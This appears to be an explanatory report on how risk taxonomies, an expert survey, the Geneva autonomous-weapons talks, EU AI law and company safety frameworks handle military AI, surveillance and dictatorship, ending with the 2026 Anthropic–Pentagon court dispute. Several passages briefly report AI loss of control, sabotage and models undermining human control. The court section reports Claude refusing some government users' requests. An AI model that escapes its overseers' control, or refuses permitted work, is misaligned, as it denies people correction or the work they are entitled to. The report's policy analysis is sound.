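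A shift in the balance of power could be an existential risk in itself only if it gave one side a decisive strategic advantage, and that side made the advantage permanent and used it to close off most of humanity's better futures. A temporary lead, or one that left other countries free to govern themselves, would not qualify. Whether an advantage is decisive and lasting depends partly on whether weaker states could still catch up, steal the technology or retaliate. On current evidence, nuclear-armed states probably could retaliate, which makes a decisive advantage over all of them unlikely. Pursuing such an advantage is already a risk factor, because governments that try can start a war or lose control of what they build.

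## How do risk taxonomies and expert surveys sort these harms?

A taxonomy of AI risks is a list of categories that helps a company or ministry check whether it has overlooked a risk. Slattery and colleagues merged 74 of them into the MIT AI Risk Repository. Autonomous weapons, surveillance or dictatorship may appear under quite different headings in two of these lists because their compilers were answering different questions.

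### Cause, severity, topic and intent

Grey and Segerie sort risks by cause and by severity. The causes are misuse, in which people deliberately do harm with AI; misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend; and systemic effects, which are unplanned results of AI's spread through society. They put autonomous weapons under misuse, and power concentration under systemic effects.

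On their severity scale, a risk becomes catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, whether or not those people die. One of their examples of a catastrophic risk is AI surveillance that lets governments control hundreds of millions of people. A totalitarian regime that nobody could remove would be existential.

The Repository sorts risks mainly by topic, into seven domains divided into 24 categories. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines the categories. Autonomous weapons share a category with malware and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, in the domain "malicious actors and misuse". Surveillance is in the same domain, grouped with disinformation, but leaks of personal data come under "privacy and security". Power centralization is in a domain with worse jobs and the environmental harm from data centres.

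The Repository also classifies risks by whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it arose before or after deployment, and whether anyone intended it. Of these, the table uses only intent. Where a scheme doesn't mention a case, the table applies the scheme's definitions to it.

| Harm | By cause (Grey and Segerie) | By severity (Grey and Segerie) | By topic (the Repository) | By intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
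| An army's autonomous weapons kill civilians | Misuse | Depends on how many people it affects | Malicious actors and misuse | Intended in a massacre, unintended in a botched strike |
| A government watches its whole population | Misuse, if officials mean to do harm | Catastrophic if it controls hundreds of millions | Split between malicious use and privacy | Intended |
| A dictatorship that nobody can remove | Misuse after a coup, systemic if power gathers slowly | Existential | No category of its own; the nearest is power centralization | Intended in a coup, perhaps not otherwise |
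| A race shifts the balance of power | An amplifier of other risks | Depends on what follows | Competitive dynamics, under socioeconomic and environmental harm | States want the advantage but not the danger |

Sorting harms by cause suggests who could prevent them, sorting by severity helps to set priorities, and sorting by topic shows which specialists to consult. But readers may misjudge a harm's severity if they infer it from a topic heading. Someone who finds power centralization listed beside job quality may take it for a minor economic problem, although Grey and Segerie would class its worst outcome with extinction.

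The Repository also has no good place for some military dangers. Its category for competition covers developers and states that rush out unsafe systems, but not a declining state that attacks a rising one while it still can. A false nuclear alarm would probably go under "lack of capability or robustness", along with any other software failure in critical use. Both dangers fit more easily into Vold and Harris's division, the first as a structural risk and the second as an accident.

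### How 272 experts rated the risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate the Repository's 24 categories. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

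Experts rated severity only for categories they said they knew. That left 84 potential raters for weapons and cyberattacks, 80 for power centralization, 96 for disinformation and surveillance, and 106 for loss of privacy. For each category, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

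Saeri and colleagues defined the levels separately for ten kinds of harm. These are the top three levels for the four kinds that matter most here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | A breach affecting up to a million people |
| Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | From a breach affecting over a million people to widespread surveillance |
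| Catastrophic | More than a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

Dictatorship is therefore an outcome on the scale rather than one of the 24 risks. An expert could choose that outcome when rating any of several categories, such as power centralization, disinformation or governance failure. The democracy column also comes close to testing for permanence, since a takeover counts as severe and a lock-in as catastrophic.

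For physical harm, however, a war that kills 1.1 million people gets the same rating as human extinction, so the results can't show how much of the risk the experts considered existential. The columns also don't match well. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. There is also a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. After pilot testing, they raised the catastrophic threshold because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, but they didn't raise the limit of the level below.

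### The ratings

Weapons and power centralization were both among the five categories with the highest average severity. The last column of this table comes from a separate question, in which all the experts could pick the risks that worried them most, up to three of the 24.

| Category | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic measures | Share who picked it as a top concern |
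|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design that could cause mass harm whether or not a human intended it. The race itself, classified under "competitive dynamics", also had an average severity of 3.49. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of catastrophe, or 7% with pragmatic measures. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in average severity are too small to support a ranking.

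Neither loss of privacy nor the combined category of disinformation and surveillance was in the top five for severity. Yet 22.1% of the experts picked the combined category as a top concern, which put it third. It is impossible to tell how much of the 22.1% was about surveillance, because the category also covers propaganda campaigns and automated censorship. MIT Sloan also lists surveillance among the biggest concerns for the national security sector.

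An expert could rate weapons and cyberattacks as catastrophic because of financial losses alone, without expecting any deaths, so the 21.0% for this category is not simply a forecast of war. A loss of $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and one expert commented that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than that.

The averages also hide how far the experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues report that they "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes are, and that the disagreement was greater where history offers little guidance, as with power centralization. Suppose that all 84 potential raters for weapons had given a 21% chance of catastrophe. The average would be the same if 17 of them had been certain of catastrophe and the other 67 had given it a 1% chance:

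(17 × 100% + 67 × 1%) ÷ 84 ≈ 21%

The published 95% confidence interval (15.1% to 27.5%) doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth, because it describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of opinions.

The averages may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and respondents rated the subjects they specialised in. Forecasting research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%, though one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths rather than one million. Saeri and colleagues reply that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms.

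They also write that many safety frameworks, such as rules for dams, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. But they say elsewhere that their percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Engineers can base estimates for a dam partly on records of other dams, whereas nobody has a comparable record of AI-enabled dictatorships. The survey is good evidence that specialists take weapons and power concentration very seriously, but much weaker evidence of how likely either catastrophe is.

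### Where the categories overlap

The Repository's compilers put each risk in the category that fitted it best. Saeri and colleagues admit that an AI that helps to make a biological weapon could plausibly go under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Their description is inconsistent, because they present the categories in an appendix as designed to be mutually exclusive but explain in a footnote that the compilers did not treat them that way.

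In their written comments, three experts discussed military or state power under categories other than weapons, so their ratings in those categories did not count towards the weapons score. One counted perhaps 1,000 to 100,000 casualties from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine under "dangerous capabilities". Another mentioned secret development of autonomous weapons by states under "governance failure", and gave that category a 40% chance of catastrophe. A third wrote about biased AI in military targeting and China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, under "unfair discrimination".

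Experts also disagreed about how to rate a danger that mainly makes other dangers worse. One raised the scores for competitive dynamics after reading colleagues' comments, because severe harms could be traced to a race. Another rated lack of transparency low because other categories already covered the damage it leads to. Both approaches are reasonable, but mixing them makes the scores for risk factors hard to compare.

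The same catastrophe may also appear several times in the results. If a race led a state to deploy an untested weapon that started a war, an expert could count that war under competitive dynamics, weapons and governance failure. This matters for the study's most striking finding, that 18 of the 24 categories have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If these were 18 independent dangers at exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

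1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If all 18 experts' categories described a single event, the combined probability would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer one.

The study's experts assigned most of the responsibility for preventing harm to two groups: developers of general-purpose AI, and governments, regulators and standards bodies. This suits fraud or unsafe products better than a surveillance state or a coup by a sitting president, where the government is the danger. The list of actors has no separate entry for armed forces or intelligence services, so an army that buys targeting software could count as a "deployer" of AI, as could a bank that buys a chatbot. Armed forces and intelligence services appear only in the national security sector, which the experts rated for its vulnerability to AI risks.

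### Intended harm and the risk of going undefended

Most weapons are supposed to do damage. Civilian safety engineers, by contrast, try to reduce the harm a machine does as far as is practical. Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Inherent Risk*, point out that applying the civilian approach strictly to a weapon would defeat its purpose. They write about defence systems in general, with or without AI, and divide the risk into three kinds:

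- unintended harm by the system, such as an accidental launch or debris falling on a house;
- intended harm by the system to something that poses a threat;
- harm from external threats, including an attack that the system might have stopped.

Their example is a battery of missiles that protects a city from air attack. Engineers can reduce the danger from debris and accidental launches much as they would reduce the dangers of a car. They should not try to make the missile less harmful to its target, because that harm is a matter for military decisions and the law of war. Without the battery, the city would avoid the debris, but the attacking missile would get through.

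Suppose, with invented numbers, that an undefended city has a 10% chance of an attack that would kill 500 people. The battery would cut deaths in such an attack to 100, but its debris would kill another five, and accidents at other times would kill 0.1 people on average. The expected deaths are:

Without the battery: 0.1 × 500 = 50

With the battery: 0.1 × (100 + 5) + 0.1 = 10.6

Someone who counted only the harm the battery does would see 0.6 expected deaths and might oppose the battery, although it would save about 39 lives on average.

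The battery could also change the chance of an attack. Braun and colleagues note that it may deter an enemy, but may also become a target and contribute to escalation. In this example, it would save lives on average unless it raised the chance of an attack from 10% to more than about 48%.

Saeri and colleagues' survey could not capture this kind of trade-off because it compared AI under business as usual with AI under better safeguards, and never with a world that lacked the system. One expert, rating unequal performance across groups, asked whether "harm" meant the total damage or the difference from doing without AI. Doing without a biased hiring program may just mean using a human recruiter, but a city without an air-defence system may be bombed, so leaving out this comparison could reverse the conclusion about air defence. The Repository's heading "malicious actors and misuse" has a similar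 fault, since it has no separate place for an army that uses a weapon lawfully to protect people.

Braun and colleagues' division between intended and unintended harm has problems when software chooses the targets. If a program wrongly marks a civilian as a fighter and a soldier approves the strike, the soldier intends the killing. But the civilian posed no threat, so the death should count as unintended harm. An army that records it as an intended hit will make its system look safer than it is. Anyone who uses the division to judge a decision-support system therefore needs an independent check on who was killed.

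The division is also less useful for surveillance and dictatorship. The engineering standard that Braun and colleagues cite defines harm as damage to health, property or the environment. A system that let a government watch every opponent without injuring anyone would cause no harm under that definition. Saeri and colleagues' scale suits these cases better because it includes rights, democracy and privacy.

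The estimate of the external threat is the easiest part to manipulate. Braun and colleagues call such threats extremely hard to calculate, partly because they depend on other people's future decisions and because the political situation can change during the decades a weapon may take to develop. A government that wants the weapon can exaggerate the threat, and much of the evidence will be secret. In the example, the battery saves lives on average if the chance of attack is above about 0.03%, but only a much larger threat would justify a more expensive or more dangerous weapon.

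## Which rules cover which harms, and what falls between them?

Engineers can leave a weapon's intended harm to the law of war only if that law covers how armies use the weapon. Three sets of rules now deal with dangerous AI, and each applies a different test. Diplomats in Geneva look at what a weapon can do, European legislators at the purpose an AI system serves, and AI companies at whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Some military and intelligence uses don't have to be examined under any of the three.

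### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the Guardian, reports that the members have not adopted a new law regulating a weapon in 30 years. A 2003 protocol does, however, cover clearing unexploded munitions.

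Autonomous weapons have been on the agenda for over a decade. At the previous review conference, in 2021, Russia, the United States and other countries opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the members only let an expert group continue its discussions, according to News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). That group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

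Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report at a preparatory meeting a few days later. In an automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he says the experts agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. He says they also agreed that the law of war applies to such systems, that people must exercise control and judgment to comply with that law, and that people remain accountable.

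Several governments regretted what the experts had dropped to arrive at this text. Brazil complained that it no longer required these weapons to be reliable and predictable, or their use to be traceable. Brazil also complained that the text did not recognise that existing law already forbids weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. France's list of issues the experts still had to discuss included limits on a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission, which is the item closest to loss of control.

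What the rules will cover depends mostly on how they define a lethal autonomous weapon system. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, describes one as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In September the chair explained, in another United Nations transcript, that the test is what a system can do. The experts had rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function, which would have let a manufacturer escape the rules by describing a drone as something else.

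The chair also said that the definition covers a system that decides which tanks to hit after people have chosen tanks as a category, but may not cover one when people have picked out a particular formation themselves. A lawyer could argue either way about the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where the operators chose the station and the software chose the exact point to hit.

The Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026. Its members gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument on how the law of war applies to these weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. It could become a binding protocol or a set of recommendations.

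According to Yeni Şafak, the conference president, Julien Thöni, said that some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop". The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), gives the word as "elaborate". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

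### Where governments and the Red Cross stand

Russia told the September meeting that the law of war applies fully to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) lists methods Russia considers sufficient, including testing, operator training, a way to switch the weapon off, and limits on the kinds of target, the area and the time of an attack. Russia also argues that machines could spare civilians because they don't get tired or frightened.

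The United States praised the report and asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings each year. It wanted the experts to work out in more detail how existing law applies, and governments to tell one another voluntarily how they comply. Its September statement doesn't reject a treaty, but according to press reports from November, the United States opposed a binding one. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians deliberately stalled, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept.

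Far more states support the treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to agree on one within a year. RBC-Ukraine, also relaying the Guardian, reports that the United States proposed spending five years on the mandate, and that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can agree on treaties in 15 months. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. In Geneva, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states speaking for a treaty. The numbers may differ partly because a state can want an instrument without wanting it to be binding.

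Other states fall between these camps. Turkey joined the consensus in September but said that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. Singapore said that many people see a binding treaty as the "gold standard", but warned that one without the main developers of these weapons would hardly work.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people directly, and that restrict the rest. It thinks existing law already limits these weapons but leaves some questions open. After the conference, it added a reason from outside its usual field, saying that AI systems were showing they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them (ABC Color, *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas*, 2026).

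Campaigners have gone further. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), one of the group's officials spoke of the "existential dangers" of autonomous weapons. But the rules these groups propose are about unlawful killing, biased targeting and accountability. Someone worried about human extinction could support all of them and still want a separate agreement on AI that escapes control.

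Russia claims that existing law is enough, but the law has not stopped Russian pilots from hunting civilians with drones in Ukraine. Some of these drones trail a fibre-optic cable, so jamming can't cut the pilot off and a human stays in command until impact. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, according to the Lieber Institute's figures, and casualties were 120% higher than in 2024. The law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, but it was not enforced in these cases. Most treaty supporters describe a different problem, and a treaty requiring human control would not have stopped these pilots, who already had full control.

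Nuclear command is outside the convention, which deals with conventional weapons. In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution demanding that humans keep control over nuclear command systems that include AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Russia voted against it. So did the United States, Britain and France, although they have publicly promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions. The resolution also envisaged the elimination of nuclear weapons, which may explain part of the opposition.

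### Exclusions in European AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the strictest rules of any major AI law. It bans some uses outright, such as building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. But it does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if the user is a private contractor.

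The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army passes its face-recognition software to the police, the police must comply with the Act. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and the army must also comply, although the army's own use remains excluded.

The legislators gave two reasons: the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is the more suitable framework for AI used with lethal force. The second reason is sensible, but it relies on diplomats in Geneva and elsewhere to write the rules.

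The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. It does not cover national defence. Governments also need not apply it to work that protects their national security, on the understanding that this work complies with international human rights law and respects democratic institutions. This condition addresses the danger of dictatorship, which few other AI rules do, but it adds little to what human rights law already requires. A government intent on staying in power may also describe its opponents as a security threat to claim the exemption.

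A second part of the AI Act deals with general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The EU published a voluntary code of practice in 2025 to help companies comply. Its safety chapter, meant for makers of the most advanced models, lists four risks they must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

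Companies that sign the chapter must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Mass surveillance or a seizure of power could be among them, but only if a company decides that its model makes either one a serious enough risk. The exclusion for military use refers to AI systems, while these duties apply to the underlying models, so the most natural reading is that a company offering a model to the European public must still assess the four risks even if armies also buy it.

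### What triggers a company's safeguards

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that set capability thresholds for their models. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards, such as stronger security or more careful checks before release.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework covers mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in 2026, focuses on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research.

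None of the three has a threshold for surveillance or dictatorship. Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation comes closest to covering dictatorship, because a ruler could use a highly manipulative model to change what voters believe. For shifts in power, the nearest is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which Anthropic watches partly because very fast progress could upset the global balance of power. But that threshold measures how much research a model can do, regardless of which country uses it.

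These omissions have a practical reason. A company can test whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous virus, but not whether a president will use the model to track judges. Tracking judges also takes no remarkable ability, since software much weaker than today's leading models can match phone records to addresses. Companies therefore deal with such uses, if at all, through terms of use and contracts, which depend on what each customer agrees to.

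| Harm | War and arms control | European AI law | Company thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An autonomous weapon kills civilians | The law of war applies; special rules are still under discussion | Excluded if the use is purely military | None for the weapon itself |
| AI misleads nuclear commanders | A non-binding resolution | Excluded | None, though some cover help with making nuclear weapons |
| Loss of control | Covered only through human control over attacks | One of the code's four named risks | Covered, under several names |
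| An intelligence service watches the opposition | Human rights law, which also applies in war | Excluded as national security; police use is covered | None |
| A coup with AI | No special rules | Security work has to respect democratic institutions | None |
| One state gains a decisive lead | A ban on aggression, but not on the lead | None | Indirect, through automated research |

Loss of control is the only harm in the table that both appears in the EU's code and has its own company thresholds, even though nobody has yet seen a catastrophic case. Surveillance, which governments already practise on a huge scale, has no company threshold. One reason is that the code and the frameworks focus on dangers that come from a model's abilities, while surveillance and coups depend more on who has the model.

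### One program under three sets of rules

Suppose a European company sells a general-purpose language model. An army adapts it to read intercepted messages and location records, and to rank people by how likely they are to be enemy fighters. An officer looks at each name near the top and approves or rejects a strike. The example is invented, but it resembles press descriptions of Lavender. Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States have used AI-based targeting for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran.

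In Geneva, this program would probably not count as an autonomous weapon, because an officer approves each strike and the program can't fire anything. The officer still has to follow the general law of war. States that have joined the relevant treaty must also review new weapons before using them, but a program that ranks names may not count as a weapon, and each army does its own review. According to RBC-Ukraine, the UN draft required a human to check targets that AI had selected in advance, until American and Russian delegates had that requirement removed in September. The rule might have covered at least some programs like this one.

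European AI law doesn't cover the army's use because it is purely military. The company may have to assess its model for the four named risks, but an engineer could do that in good faith without checking how well the model distinguishes fighters from civilians.

The company's own thresholds would not help either, because ranking people by their phone records requires no skill with pathogens, hacking or AI research. If the model had crossed a threshold for some other reason, the company would add safeguards against that danger, such as refusing questions about pathogens, but the army could still use the model to rank names.

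The officer's approval is therefore the main protection, and none of these rules sets a minimum time for it. Antena 3 reports that the Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran. Suppose that an army has to approve 1,000 strikes in a day and spends half an hour on each:

1,000 × 0.5 hours = 500 hours, or about 63 officers working eight hours each

At one minute per strike, the work takes under 17 hours, and three officers are enough. A human approves every strike in both armies, so neither program would count as an autonomous weapon, even though the second army could hardly verify anything. A court might later find that its officers had not taken feasible precautions, but only if somebody brought a case and got access to secret records.

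Even these protections can disappear when another agency uses the same program. If a domestic intelligence service uses it to rank protest organisers instead of fighters, the law of war no longer applies, because there is no war. The AI Act does not apply either, because it excludes national security. Human rights law still applies, as do any requirements set by the country's own courts and parliament. But if the police did the same work to investigate crimes, the AI Act would govern it, and some versions would be illegal. A government that wanted to avoid the Act would therefore have a reason to move this work from the police to the intelligence service.

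In both cases, general law covers the harm to some extent, mostly after it has happened. The gap is that nobody outside the user's own government has to examine the program beforehand.

### Should the regimes stay separate?

Separate regimes let people judge the harms they understand. A military lawyer knows how to weigh a target's importance against the danger to nearby civilians. A biologist can test whether a model's advice on viruses works, and a judge can ask why the police wanted a particular person's records. A single authority would need all these skills. It would also have trouble getting information, since armies would not share their target lists with an office that also inspects chatbots.

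Combining the rules could also make them worse, because civilian safety standards don't suit weapons that are meant to do harm. A government that had to accept limits on submarine-tracking software to get rules on face recognition would probably refuse both.

These are good arguments for having several bodies of experts, but they don't justify the gap, because dividing the work succeeds only if someone covers each case the others leave out. EU legislators left lethal force to international law. The diplomats working on that law have concentrated on weapons that attack without human intervention, which leaves out targeting software when an officer makes the final decision. The companies' frameworks cover extreme abilities, so they miss ordinary targeting and surveillance, which don't require such abilities.

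A modest remedy would keep the regimes separate but attach a condition to every exclusion. A government that exempts its intelligence service from an AI law would have to name a security-cleared court or committee to examine the service's programs before use, with access to the logs afterwards. An army could do something similar for targeting software. This body could be separate from the one that regulates chatbots, but it would have to be independent of the agency it checks. A government planning to abuse the software would be the least likely to create such a body.

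### Would a weapons treaty set a precedent?

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that an agreement on autonomous weapons would set the precedent that states will need for advanced AI. Diplomats would have shown that rival powers can restrict a valuable use of AI. Critics on LessWrong reply that campaigning for such an agreement might use up goodwill among governments and armed forces without reducing the risks from either technology. Officials who come to see AI safety as a movement against their weapons may stop listening to evidence of loss of control.

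The Geneva talks have produced a little of what Aguirre hoped for. Russia, China and the United States joined the consensus on a definition of autonomous weapons based on what a system can do. Any agreement on advanced AI would need that kind of definition, because a dangerous model has no fixed purpose. The three countries also accepted that people must exercise control and judgment over these weapons, even if they disagree about what this requires.

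So far, though, the main precedent is that one determined government can hold up all the others. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take it to another forum, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, which most countries have since renounced. Diplomats warned in 2021 that such a treaty would be of little use if the states that make these weapons stayed out. Supporters can answer that it might still make the weapons disreputable. That argument is much weaker for advanced AI, because very few countries can build the most capable models, and an agreement without the United States or China would leave most of the danger in place.

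The critics' fear that campaigning for a ban loses goodwill is hard to test. In 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a resolution that did little more than arrange informal talks in Geneva on military AI. It passed by 167 votes to 5. Years of pressure for a ban may have made the two countries reluctant to discuss military AI in that setting, or they may have been reluctant anyway. But the United States said in November that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons at their summit. If the campaign has lost goodwill, that hasn't stopped the two governments that matter most from discussing the subject.

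The most useful precedent for later negotiators would be a way to check compliance by confirming what a drone's software can do without revealing its code. Whether a drone needs its pilot depends partly on software that an inspector can't see from outside, and agreements on advanced AI would face the same difficulty. The Geneva talks are still some way from such a method. In September, for example, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require a state to share source code or training data.

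## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon turn on?

AI companies deal with weapons and surveillance mostly through contracts, and in 2026 a dispute over one contract reached two American courts. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but he would not accept that a supplier should make the final decision.

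### From a contract term to a security risk

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and at the time the Pentagon did not treat either limit as a security risk.

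In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand applied to other companies too.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

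In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from having any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal papers followed in early March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

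### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws that use similar terms for the danger but define it differently. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage it, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
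| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August) | Upheld, two to one (25 September) |

In California, the government's case weakened during the litigation. In a four-page memo, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that a model doesn't change once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the company can't access it or see what users ask it. The government offered nothing to rebut this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

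That left distrust, which the memo blamed partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She thought the government's behaviour didn't fit a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the same product, Michael had kept negotiating, and officials were later discussing how to work with Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cyber skills. But Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

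The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority held that this counts as manipulating how the product works. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as having no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Those intentions made no difference because, on his reading, this law doesn't require a bad motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after delivery. The majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

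Different definitions explain most of the split, but the judges also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin thought it wanted to make an example of a critic, while Katsas thought it acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Lin was also reviewing more of the government's actions than Katsas was, including Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, which are harder to explain as a disagreement over a contract.

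The majority gave two kinds of evidence that Claude might fail the military. First, Claude had refused some requests from government users. In the one case that Lin describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. That is weak evidence about a version made for national security work. Second, there was a dispute over an overseas operation, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when talking to another contractor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. A commander could accept that answer and still wonder whether Anthropic would object to a later operation.

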